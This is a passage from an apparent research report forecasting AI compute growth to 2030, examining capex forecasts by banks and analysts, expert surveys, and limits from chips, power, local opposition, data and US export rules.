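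Small errors in the counts also change the ceiling a lot. If the third value were 85 instead of 77, the ceiling would rise from 170 to about 610. At 88, it would be above 40,000, which is effectively no ceiling. This happens because the formula's denominator, b² − ac, is zero when growth is exponential. When growth is nearly exponential, the denominator is a small difference between two large numbers, and a modest error in any of the counts can change it by more than its own size. Sandberg and colleagues found the same weakness in fits that use many more points.

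More data helps only slowly, because logistic growth slows only slightly at first. Its growth rate is k·(1 − y/L), so when y is a tenth of the ceiling L, the rate has fallen by only a tenth. Something that would otherwise double every year is then growing by a factor of 1.87 a year. At half the ceiling the factor is 1.41, which is easy to notice, but going from a tenth to half takes just over three years, and yearly counts would add only about three observations in that time.

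The counts vary by chance. If models came out independently, a year with an expected 22 releases would often bring as few as 17 or as many as 27. That much noise would easily hide a change from 2 to 1.87. It is safer to fit the yearly additions than the running totals, which contain the same noise but look smooth regardless because each total includes all the earlier ones.

Epoch AI faced a simpler version of the problem when it compared a straight line with an exponential as fits to the yearly number of notable models. It used the Bayesian information criterion, which scores a curve by how closely it fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. Lower scores are better. On data from 2010 to 2024, the straight line scored 59 and the exponential 71. When the data started in 2000, the exponential scored 112 and the straight line 124. A gap of 12 points corresponds to odds of about 400 to 1,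 so the test strongly favoured a different curve depending on the starting year. The straight line gives 68 notable models in 2030, and the exponential gives 162. Epoch AI used the exponential for its median, partly because the number of AI publications has also grown exponentially.

Forecasters can know a benchmark's ceiling and still misjudge how quickly scores will approach it. SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, has a maximum score of 100 per cent, and faulty questions probably lower the practical limit to between 90 and 95. When the best score was 72 per cent, some forecasters reasoned that progress was on the steep part of an S-curve and that the best score would be near 90 by the end of 2025. Epoch AI reported that it was about 80 at the end of the year.

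## Forecasts by analysts and experts, and how earlier ones fared

Bank analysts and market research firms forecast future investment, which is an input to Epoch AI's scenarios for model counts. Most expect one more year of rapid growth, in 2027, followed by slow or no growth in 2028.

### Spending in 2027 and 2028

Many of these forecasts cover five American hyperscalers: Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. In September 2026 Goldman Sachs strategists predicted that the five would spend $1.2 trillion on AI infrastructure in 2027, according to Eastmoney's *高盛料明年超大规模云服务商AI资本支出增长逾50%至1.2万亿美元* (2026). UDN's *高盛預測 雲端大咖將放緩AI支出* (2026) reported that they expected $800 billion in 2026 and $1.4 trillion in 2028. TrendForce, which adds four Chinese companies, has raised its forecast for spending growth in 2027 from 50 to 60 per cent, taking its total past $1.5 trillion, according to EconoTimes'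 *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Bloomberg (2026) reported that JPMorgan's credit strategists expect AI-related capital spending to nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027 and then level off.

The Swiss bank UBS expected a sharper slowdown for four of the companies, excluding Oracle, according to Read's *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. The credit rating agency S&P Global Ratings added SpaceX to the five, according to Gibson's *AI infrastructure investment will power past $1,3trn by 2027* (2026). The research firm Gartner used a much broader definition that covers all spending on AI infrastructure, according to Business Standard's *AI infrastructure spending set to jump 53% to $2.4 trn in 2027*. On 3 December 2026 Goldman Sachs published a second forecast, for the whole world, which Eastmoney's *高盛：2028年全球AI基础设施资本支出或达2万亿美元*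 (2026) summarised.

| Forecaster | Date | Covers | 2027 total, $ trillion | Growth in 2026 | Growth in 2027 | Growth in 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | Summer 2026 | Four US companies | 0.84 | 76% | 25% | 6% |
| Consensus shown by Vanguard | 2026 | Companies not named | 1.1 | 87% | 42% | 9% |
| Goldman Sachs strategists | September 2026 | Five US companies | 1.2 | 100% | 54% | 12% |
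| S&P Global Ratings | August 2026 | Six US companies | over 1.3 | | | slower |
| Goldman Sachs, worldwide | December 2026 | All AI infrastructure | 1.34 | | 56% | 50% |
| JPMorgan | Late 2026 | AI-related spending | 1.4 | | nearly 100% | about 0% |
| TrendForce | October 2026 | Five US and four Chinese companies | over 1.5 | 106% | 60% | |
| Gartner | 2026 | All AI infrastructure, broadly defined | 2.4 | | 53% | |

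Morgan Stanley forecasts growth of 93, 61 and 14 per cent in the three years, almost the same pattern as Goldman Sachs' strategists forecast. Bank of America expects up to $1.16 trillion from the hyperscalers in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

Nearly all these forecasts are sub-exponential. In the Goldman Sachs strategists' forecast, the yearly growth factor falls from 2.0 to 1.54 and then to 1.12. JPMorgan's figures imply no growth after 2027. The bank expects the industry to spend $7 trillion building 151 gigawatts of data centres between 2027 and 2031, an average of $1.4 trillion a year, which is the same as its forecast for 2027 alone.

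More expensive servers account for part of the revenue growth forecast for 2027. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise by about 92 per cent, from $479 billion to nearly $920 billion, but shipments to rise by only 36 per cent. Revenue per server would therefore rise by about 41 per cent, partly because the systems are more powerful and partly because memory chips are scarce. TrendForce's figures do not separate the two effects.

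Goldman Sachs' two forecasts of AI spending are hard to reconcile. Its worldwide total exceeds its figure for the five companies by about $60 billion in 2026, $140 billion in 2027 and $610 billion in 2028. The two teams disagree about 2028 unless they define AI spending very differently or expect everyone else's spending to rise tenfold in two years.

The December forecast also depends heavily on projects that nobody has started to build. Goldman Sachs expects new AI data centres to add about 20 gigawatts in 2026, 35 in 2027 and 57 in 2028, but it considers only about 35 gigawatts of the 2028 figure relatively low-risk. Even on this forecast, annual additions would level off in 2028 if the other projects slip. In a separate note on American data centres, the bank said that policy changes after November's midterm elections could slow growth, according to Reuters' *US data centre boom through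 2028 will lift power and gas demand*.

### What a plateau would do to computing power

Flat capex still adds to the stock of computing power every year. The table below shows how fast the stock would grow if spending rose by 60 per cent in 2027 and then stayed flat. It assumes that the computing power sold each year grew by a factor of 2.5 up to 2026, and it ignores retired chips.

| Year | Growth factor of the stock if price-performance improves 49% a year | Growth factor if it does not improve |
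|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.43 | 1.96 |
| 2028 | 1.88 | 1.49 |
| 2029 | 1.70 | 1.33 |
| 2030 | 1.61 | 1.25 |
| 2031 | 1.57 | 1.20 |

Over the five years, the stock would grow about 20-fold with better chips and about sixfold without them, compared with 98-fold if it kept growing by a factor of 2.5 a year. With steadily improving chips, the annual growth factor would settle towards 1.49, so the stock would grow exponentially again, but more slowly.

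If capex stayed flat, companies could also buy more chips by spending less on buildings. JPMorgan expects such a shift. It estimates that by 2031 the industry's need to finance chips could be four times its need to finance powered buildings for them.

### How earlier forecasts fared

Analysts have predicted a slowdown before. Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025) reported that the consensus forecast implied growth of roughly 20 per cent at the start of both 2024 and 2025. In December 2025 the consensus forecast for 2026 was $527 billion, about 27 per cent more than Vanguard's total for 2025. The last two columns below use Vanguard's totals as actual results.

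| Forecast made | For | Growth forecast | Actual growth | Actual spending above forecast by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | 2024 | about 20% | 56% | 30% |
| Start of 2025 | 2025 | about 20% | 73% | 44% |
| December 2025 | 2026 | about 27% | 87% | 47% |

If the consensus of $1.1 trillion for 2027 proves too low by the same percentages, the companies will spend $1.4 trillion to $1.6 trillion. Growth would then be about 85 to 110 per cent, and spending would stay on its recent exponential path or rise above it. Three years from a single boom are a small sample, though. None includes a fall in spending like the slight one in 2023, so the record does not show whether analysts can recognise a turning point.

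Much of the error for 2026 arose before the companies had announced their plans. The consensus rose from $465 billion before third-quarter 2025 results to $527 billion in December, and passed $600 billion in February, according to LPL Research's *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name* (2026). By August analysts expected about $800 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracked the plans of four companies, excluding Oracle. Those plans totaled more than $640 billion in January, including an estimate for Microsoft, and between $720 billion and $745 billion in July. In October the top of the range fell to $740 billion because of the late deliveries at Microsoft.

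Estimates made further ahead have missed by more. Analysts have raised their first estimates for fiscal 2027 by an average of 183 per cent across the five hyperscalers, according to the Barron's analysis that Mint republished. The estimate for Alphabet went from $82 billion to $301 billion. The estimate for Microsoft rose least, by 78 per cent. The average revision over the past decade was 33 per cent upwards, so analysts were already guessing too low before the AI boom, but by much less.

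In November 2025, UBS's *Robust fundamentals justify higher AI capex* (2025) predicted that worldwide AI capex would grow by 25 per cent a year and reach $1.3 trillion in 2030, which implied about $700 billion in 2027. UBS now expects about double that in 2027, roughly $1.4 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). The bank's summer forecast put four companies' 2026 spending at $673 billion, UDN reported, about 8 per cent below what the companies now plan.

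RBC Wealth Management once forecast a near-plateau in spending, estimating that four companies would spend $620 billion in 2026 and $637 billion in 2027. Those companies' plans for 2026 alone are now well above both figures. In June 2026 the consensus forecast was that the hyperscalers would spend $920 billion in 2027, an increase of 22 per cent, according to *AI弹药远远还没耗尽！高盛预计2027年科技巨头资本开支规模达1.4万亿美元* (龙, 2026). By September the consensus had risen to $1.1 trillion.

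### Whether the flat consensus reflects a limit

The consensus in Vanguard's chart is about $1.1 trillion for 2027 and 2029, and about $1.2 trillion for 2028 and 2030. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) seems to use the same estimates. It reported that five hyperscalers had spent $1.1 trillion in five years and that analysts expected another $5.3 trillion by 2030. Vanguard's figures add up to $1.1 trillion for 2021 to 2025 and about $5.4 trillion for 2026 to 2030.

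There is no obvious economic reason for spending to fall in 2029 and recover in 2030. Rounding could explain it, since $1.14 trillion and $1.16 trillion would appear as 1.1 and 1.2. A change in which analysts provide estimates could also explain it. Suppose three analysts forecast $1.0 trillion, $1.2 trillion and $1.4 trillion for 2028, an average of $1.2 trillion. If the third publishes nothing for 2029 and the other two forecast $1.05 trillion and $1.25 trillion, the average falls to $1.15 trillion even though both expect growth. Neither Vanguard nor S&P Global gives the number of analysts behind each year's figure, so this second explanation is a guess.

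An average forecast can also hide disagreement among analysts. S&P Global found that investment booms usually go through four phases, which it calls build, stretch, overshoot and digest, and that investment falls in the last one. If half the analysts expected $1.8 trillion in 2030 and half expected a slump to $0.6 trillion, the average would be $1.2 trillion, which none of them had forecast.

S&P Global Ratings generally assumes in its models that revenue growth will accelerate and capex growth will slow after 2028. Apollo's *Peak Growth in AI Capex May Be Behind Us*, a note from an American investment firm, gives a version of the consensus that is not flat, with capex rising from about $1 trillion in 2026 to $2 trillion in 2030, or about 19 per cent a year. Its starting point is higher than Vanguard's, which suggests that it covers more companies.

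There is also evidence that some analysts have a real limit in mind. Goldman Sachs' strategists pointed to shortages of power, workers and memory chips, and to companies' growing need to borrow. In June they had based their main forecast for 2027, $1.1 trillion, on the size of the railway and car-industry booms relative to the economy. They based their high scenario, $1.4 trillion, on the cash the companies generate and the amount bond investors could lend.

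Oracle expects its own capex to peak in its fiscal years 2027 and 2028 and to fall in fiscal 2029, which begins in June 2028, UDN reported. Alphabet, by contrast, expects to spend significantly more in 2027, and Microsoft expects its spending to rise further in the first half of that year. Neither statement covers 2028. The forecasts for 2027 therefore rest partly on companies' stated plans, while those for 2029 and 2030 rest mostly on judgement, so the flat line is weak evidence of a ceiling on spending.

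### The forecasters' interests

Many of these forecasters make money from the boom. JPMorgan expects AI-focused companies to sell $450 billion of investment-grade bonds in 2027, up from $368 billion in 2026, and banks earn fees on such sales. UBS's forecast of November 2025 appeared in a note that advised investors with few AI shares to buy more. Colette Kress, interim chief of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, predicted in August that the five hyperscalers would spend about $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to the German stock-market article *Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta* (2026).

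Forecasts since 2024 have been too low, although one would expect these interests to push them up. Kress's figure is only 8 per cent above the Goldman Sachs strategists' figure for the same five companies. The plateau that JPMorgan forecasts would be bad news for the companies whose bonds the bank sells. The published estimates may even be lower than professional investors' private ones. A portfolio manager at the fund company DWS said in the summer that investors' own forecasts for 2027 were far above the analysts', UDN reported.

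Some of the lowest forecasts come from smaller research firms. Entext, in London, expects growth to slow to about 25 per cent in 2027. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) reports another forecast from a London firm, that the four largest hyperscalers will spend $1.8 trillion "through 2028". If that covers 2027 and 2028, spending would average $900 billion a year, about a quarter more than in 2026. If it also includes 2026, spending would have to fall sharply after that year.

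In September 2025, Epoch AI, which does not sell bonds, shares or chips, concluded in *AI 2030* that exponential growth in compute and investment would probably continue until 2030. A year later, that forecast looks better than those the banks were making at the time. But one more year of growth is a weak test of the method, because extrapolating a trend always does well while the trend lasts.

### Surveys of experts

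The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its 339 experts include AI scientists, economists and people from industry (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute puts the same questions to about 60 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the American public.

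In November and December 2025 the panel forecast how many gigawatts of hyperscale data centres would be operating worldwide at the end of 2030. Only sites of at least 100 megawatts counted, and these totalled 36 gigawatts in 2024. The median forecasts were 92 gigawatts from the experts, 86 from the superforecasters and 83 from the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The experts' median implies growth of about 17 per cent a year.

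The experts' median forecast already looks low. Goldman Sachs expects the world to add 112 gigawatts of AI data centres from 2026 to 2028. If only half of that went into sites above 100 megawatts, the total capacity of such sites would reach 92 gigawatts by the end of 2028, even if nothing had been built in 2025. But the median was well within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62 to 108 gigawatts, so the experts may have relied on the agency's work.

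In the same survey, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 14 per cent on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent shortly after the survey closed. In an earlier round, according to the website Aigazine, the panel's median forecast for private investment in AI in 2030 was $260 billion, twice the $130 billion of 2024, or growth of about 12 per cent a year. Private investment is a different measure from the capex of listed companies.

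In a survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (METR, 2025), experts and superforecasters estimated how likely it was that AI's help with research would make effective compute grow three times as fast by 2029. Effective compute combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the algorithms that run on it. In the survey question, it was to be measured by a hypothetical panel of experts judging the economic value of different models. The median answer was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters. Both groups thought that a large acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely and that better algorithms were a more likely cause. Better algorithms also fit the recent speed-up in OpenAI's pretraining better than a surge in chip supply would.

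*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* covers an older tournament, whose forecasts closed in October 2022. Participants estimated how much the compute for the most expensive AI experiment would cost by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Those who argued for low figures expected less than $40 million by 2024 and less than $110 million by 2030, partly because training costs had stayed near $10 million for several years. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than five months after the forecasts closed. If the leaked figures for its training are right, the run took at least 54 million chip-hours. Even at a dollar an hour, that would have cost at least $54 million, which is above their limit for 2024.

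### Prediction platforms

Prediction platforms offer little on spending beyond 2026. On Manifold, where people bet with play money, bettors on the question *Google, Amazon, Meta & Microsoft Total Capex for 2027* put the chance that the four companies would spend $800 billion or more at 23 per cent. The most popular answer was $600 billion to $800 billion. The companies plan to spend at least $720 billion in 2026, so these odds imply that spending will probably grow slowly or fall. But hardly anyone has bet on the question, and its lowest answer is written as "more than $400 billion" when it must mean less. The question also excludes finance leases in most cases, so its total is smaller than some published ones.

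In August 2026, the forecasting company FutureSearch put the chance of a significant pullback in AI capital spending by the end of the year at 13 per cent. This estimate included the risk that someone would interpret the question too literally and count a few cancelled projects as a pullback. Good Judgment Open asks what the power capacity of the largest American AI data centre planned for completion by the end of 2030 will be, according to Epoch AI's data on 18 December 2026. When the question opened, the largest was Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, at 3,328 megawatts. Because the question is about announced plans, a company could change the answer before building anything.

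None of these surveys and platforms includes a question about how many frontier developers there will be in 2030. The closest is the Forecasting Research Institute's question about when three companies with five or fewer employees will each be worth at least $10 billion. The median expert gave even odds that this would happen by the end of 2032, but those companies would not have to develop AI models.

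Early in 2026 the research firm Dell'Oro predicted that worldwide data centre capex would rise from nearly $1 trillion in 2026 to $1.7 trillion in 2030, according to Business Journal Daily (2026). It expected Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft to account for nearly $600 billion of the 2026 total and about half of the 2030 total. This implies that investment would spread more widely, with the four companies' spending growing by about 9 per cent a year and everyone else's by about 21 per cent. Dell'Oro expected rapid growth especially among AI developers and specialist cloud companies. However, the four companies have already overtaken its estimate for 2026, and a larger total for everyone else could come from many new competitors or from OpenAI and Anthropic building their own data centres.

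## Engineering studies of physical and legal limits

Some analysts who expect spending to flatten after 2027 cite shortages of power, workers and memory chips. Such shortages rarely stop growth. If suppliers of a scarce part can enlarge their factories by 50 per cent a year, output can still grow exponentially, but no faster than that unless output per part rises. These shortages start to limit growth when demand grows faster than suppliers can expand.

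### Chips

An AI chip combines logic dies, which do the calculations, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feed them data. Advanced packaging joins the two on a thin, densely wired layer of silicon. A shortage of logic dies, HBM or packaging delays the finished chip.

Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of AI chip components went to Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon in 2025. It converted their chip sales into quantities of components, allowing for the weeks between making each component and shipping the chip. The four companies used more than 90 per cent of the packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 per cent of the advanced logic dies. They could have obtained more dies by outbidding phone and laptop makers. Other customers had little packaging or memory to give up, so making more AI chips required new production lines.

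According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the tightest constraint on AI chip production in late 2024 and early 2025, until the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC expanded its capacity. Memory then ran short, partly because each new chip needs more of it. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. The four companies' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to continue through 2027 and the supply of advanced logic to tighten over the next few years.

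TSMC's packaging capacity grew from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, by the midpoints of the estimates Epoch AI used. Yearly growth slowed from a factor of 2.6 to 1.9. But computing power can grow faster than the number of wafers. Average packaging capacity roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the computing power sold tripled, so each wafer carried about 1.5 times as much computing power. TSMC predicts that a package will hold 48 times as many computing transistors in 2029 as in 2024, a factor of 2.2 a year, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *Yet another AI Chip Bottleneck in Asia*. Some of that gain will probably come from larger packages, which take up more of each wafer.

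The supply of a component can grow very fast even while it is scarce, as has happened with memory. Epoch AI found that the total memory bandwidth of the AI chips shipped (the rate at which they can read their memory) grew by a factor of 4.0 to 4.5 a year, faster than their computing power. Suppliers also have a strong incentive to expand. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines, and the machines to equip them, at SK Hynix, one of the three companies that make high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

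One forecast nevertheless implies a marked slowdown. In *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026), Counterpoint Research forecasts that manufacturers will ship more than 130 million AI chips over five years, for almost $2 trillion. Epoch AI estimates that spending was $196 billion in 2025. From that base, spending would have to grow by only about 25 per cent a year to total almost $2 trillion between 2026 and 2030. Counterpoint and Epoch may define chip revenue differently, but this is far below the recent growth rate of 70 per cent a year.

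TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the world's most advanced logic chips and also packages most leading AI chips. Dependence on TSMC does not cap growth in an ordinary year, but a long interruption there would hit almost every American competitor at once. Intel is offering an alternative to TSMC's packaging, but that would not replace lost chip production.

### Power and sites

Running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, close to the peak demand of New York State. Epoch AI estimated this by multiplying the number of chips by their rated power, then by 2.5 to include the rest of each site's power use. The estimate assumes all the chips run at full power at the same time, so actual demand is lower.

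Few countries could supply 30 gigawatts of electricity. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, that would take up about half of France's generating capacity and 90 per cent of Britain's. Most of the growth will therefore probably happen in the United States and China.

Forecasts for 2030 differ widely. Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA), in its latest *World Energy Outlook*, expects data centres of all kinds to grow from 120 to 240 gigawatts by then, with three quarters of the increase going to AI. McKinsey's *Data center demands* gives figures for AI alone, as does a projection by the research organisation RAND, reproduced in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The first row below adds the IEA's 90 new gigawatts for AI to Epoch AI's 30.

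| Forecast | AI power in 2025, GW | AI power in 2030, GW | Yearly factor, power | Yearly factor, computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEA | 30 | 120 | 1.32 | 1.9 |
| McKinsey | 44 | 156 | 1.29 | 1.8 |
| RAND | 21 | 327 | 1.73 | 2.5 |

The last column assumes that computing power per watt improves by a factor of 1.43 a year, the ratio of the growth in the largest sites' computing power to the growth in their electrical power. On the IEA's forecast, the world's AI computing power would grow about 24-fold in five years, a quarter of the 98-fold growth at the recent rate. RAND's projection allows the faster growth only because it assumes that chip supply keeps growing exponentially, so it describes how much power AI would need rather than how much grids can deliver.

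The IEA's forecast may prove too low. Goldman Sachs expects the world to add 112 gigawatts by the end of 2028, which is more than the IEA expects by 2030. The IEA has also raised its own forecast slightly. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, from the IEA, projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. The new outlook projects 1,000, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). The agency wrote that bottlenecks in packaging, memory and power equipment "moderate our outlook", so its forecast already accounts for the chip shortage and is not independent evidence of a limit on power.

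Power already limits growth in some places. Planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more electricity than the local grids can now supply at their peak. Some developers are therefore building their own gas-fired plants, which the IEA expects to supply 15 to 27 gigawatts by 2030, mostly in the United States. A plant without a grid connection needs 30 to 70 per cent more capacity than the data centre requires, to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in load. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70 per cent in 2025.

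The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, argued that money can ease this limit. Power generation makes up only about 7 per cent of a data centre's cost, so a developer could pay double for fast delivery with little effect on the total. An extra $100 billion for 100 gigawatts of generation would equal 20 years of the turbine makers' capital spending. The argument is persuasive for equipment but weaker for transmission lines, which need permits as well as money. Patel also thought that a shortage of construction workers might be the worst bottleneck.

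Construction delays new capacity more than it limits the total, since companies can build many sites at once. Epoch AI's two-year figure for a gigawatt site runs from the first land clearing visible by satellite to the date the site can draw a gigawatt. Most gigawatt sites running at the end of 2031 must therefore break ground by the end of 2029. Their owners will have to commit roughly $30 billion per gigawatt, by Epoch AI's estimate, well before they know what demand will be.

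### Local opposition

Higher spending is less effective against voter opposition than against a turbine shortage. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

Other counts differ slightly. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) gives a consulting firm's figure of 44 restrictive results, 21 of them in Ohio, while WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* counts places instead of questions. One of those communities, Wilmington, voted on four zoning changes, which would account for the whole difference in Ohio if the other 17 had one question each. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports the election site Ballotpedia's count for all of 2026, in which 46 of 47 decided measures favoured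 limits. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents.

The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) describes local votes, not statewide ones, so its full headline, that all ten states voted to ban data centres, is wrong. The article identifies at least six local bans. Many of the other measures cap a site's power, typically at 25 megawatts, or halt approvals for a period such as 180 days. A 25-megawatt cap still rules out a gigawatt site, which would need 40 times that much power.

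Local bans on data centers have so far had little effect on supply. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reported that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts. Another 38 gigawatts should come online by 2027. State laws often protect projects that already have approval, and a company that one town rejects can try another. Because data centers take two years to build, the 2026 votes will mainly affect capacity from about 2029.

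Statewide limits would be much harder to avoid. Campaigners in Ohio want the 2027 ballot to include a constitutional amendment that would apply the 25-megawatt cap to the whole state. In Texas, where companies plan several gigawatt sites, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has called for an immediate moratorium.

### Why longer training runs stop paying

The length of training runs would be limited even if chips and power were unlimited. A developer that starts a run is largely committed to the chips and methods it has at the time, while one that waits can start with better ones. Epoch AI found that frontier runs have lengthened by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

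Suppose a developer wants to finish on a fixed date and trains for d years beforehand. If chips and algorithms together improve by a factor of g each year, the run achieves an amount proportional to

d·g^(−d)

A longer run increases the first term but reduces the second, because it has to start earlier. The product is greatest when d = 1/ln g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of 3 a year and price-performance by a factor of 1.35, so g is 4.05 and the best length is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. A twelve-month run finishing on the same day would achieve 6 per cent less, and an eighteen-month run 30 per cent less.

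On current trends, training runs will reach this length around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If progress is faster, the best length is shorter. It falls to 5.5 months if algorithms improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and price-performance improves by 49 per cent a year, a more recent estimate. Epoch AI's trend suggests that frontier runs are already longer than that.

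Once training runs stop getting longer, training compute will grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, if everything else stays the same. Over five years, that is a 580-fold increase instead of 3,125-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, spreading a run across several sites or adding new chips partway through. Each would use up the largest run's share of the chip supply sooner.

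### Data

Training compute also depends on the supply of text. *Will We Run Out of Data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens (range 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion) and projected that developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

A rule of thumb from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study connects this stock to compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and the most efficient use of compute is about 20 tokens per parameter. Total compute is then 0.3 times the square of the number of tokens, so 300 trillion tokens are enough for a run of about 3 × 10^28 operations. If the largest run today is still the size of Grok 4, growth of 3.6 to 5 times a year would reach that level between mid-2029 and early 2030. Developers often train smaller models on more tokens per parameter than this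 because such models are cheaper to run, which would bring the date forward.

Text generated by models has replaced some of the human-written text used in training. The clearest evidence is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a more capable one. Anthropic has linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. When American companies blocked more of these exchanges, the work of Z.ai and Moonshot slowed, so the generated text must have been valuable.

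In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that the blocking mainly affects post-training, the stage that refines a model for particular tasks. Pretraining, which uses far more text, depends less on distillation. The leading developer also cannot rely on distillation, because it has no better model to copy. It can still generate practice problems whose answers a computer can check, as in mathematics and programming, but these can replace only some kinds of human writing. The recent acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining suggests that a shortage of text is not yet holding the leaders back.

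### Export rules

Governments can limit who uses chips as well as how many exist. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in any data centre worldwide that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around existing chip restrictions.

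The threshold is an aggregate performance score of 12 million, combined across linked data centres (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Business Times equates it to about 750 H100s. Running at a third of their peak speed for a year, those chips would perform about 8 × 10^24 operations, less than half the estimate for GPT-4. Operators that already supply more than the threshold must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue.

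Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the computing power it trains on and prefers overseas suppliers. It released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. A person familiar with its operations said that Moonshot expected the gap between releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it lost all overseas access, which could delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027. This is one anonymous source's worst case, and BIS will consider licences case by case. Blocking distillation also causes delays, and it had already held up Z.ai's GLM-5.5 before the rule could have had much effect.

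Even so, the rule could remove competitors from the frontier without slowing growth in the world's computing power. Suppose four developers rent 25,000 chips each from the same data centres, and the rule shuts one out. If the other three take over its chips, they have about 33,000 each, so the total is still 100,000 but there is one fewer competitor. While memory and packaging limit chip production, other buyers will also take any new chips that the excluded customers cannot.

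The handover may take time. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cited a Bloomberg report of spare computing capacity in Asia after the rule took effect. Idle chips reduce the computing power in use, though not the amount installed. If chips later became plentiful, losing Chinese customers could also reduce production.

Chinese developers have some ways around the rule. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, but the licence requirement applies there too. Smuggling is another route. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling but equals only about 1 per cent of the world's spending on AI chips in those years.

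Chinese-made chips are the more important alternative. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to train on its Ascend processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant who spoke to VOA, called 2027 "a critical year" for learning whether such systems can sustain long training runs. Chan expected the gap with American models to widen at first, but thought Chinese developers might end up less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. If so, the rule would delay competition more than reduce it.

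### The limits as they looked in 2024

In August 2024 Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which estimated the largest training run that each of four limits would permit by 2030. Power would allow about 2 × 10^29 operations, chip production 9 × 10^29 and data 2 × 10^30. Latency, the minimum time a model needs to process each batch of data however many chips it uses, would allow 3 × 10^31. Power was the tightest limit, so it set the overall ceiling at about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

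The shortage of packaging has eased since then, but memory has become scarcer. Grid connections and gas turbines are harder to get, and organised local opposition and the rule on remote access are new constraints. Data now looks less pressing because developers get more of their models' improvement from reinforcement learning and generated text.

The largest known run, Grok 4's, used 5 × 10^26 operations, far below the 2024 ceiling of 2 × 10^29. If the largest run grew 3.6 times a year from that size at the end of 2026, it would reach about 8 × 10^28 operations by the end of 2030 and pass the ceiling during 2031. Epoch AI still wrote in November 2026 that growth in training compute and costs appeared set to continue through 2030. On the IEA's forecast, even growth of 3.6 times a year would require the largest run's share of the world's computing power to nearly double each year.

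## Economic models: can revenue and finance sustain the growth?

Even if suppliers can make enough chips and grids can power them, someone has to pay for it all. Until 2025 the hyperscalers paid mostly with cash from their existing businesses. In 2026 they have spent nearly all of that cash on capex, so further growth depends on AI revenue and how much investors will put in.

### Spending against cash flow

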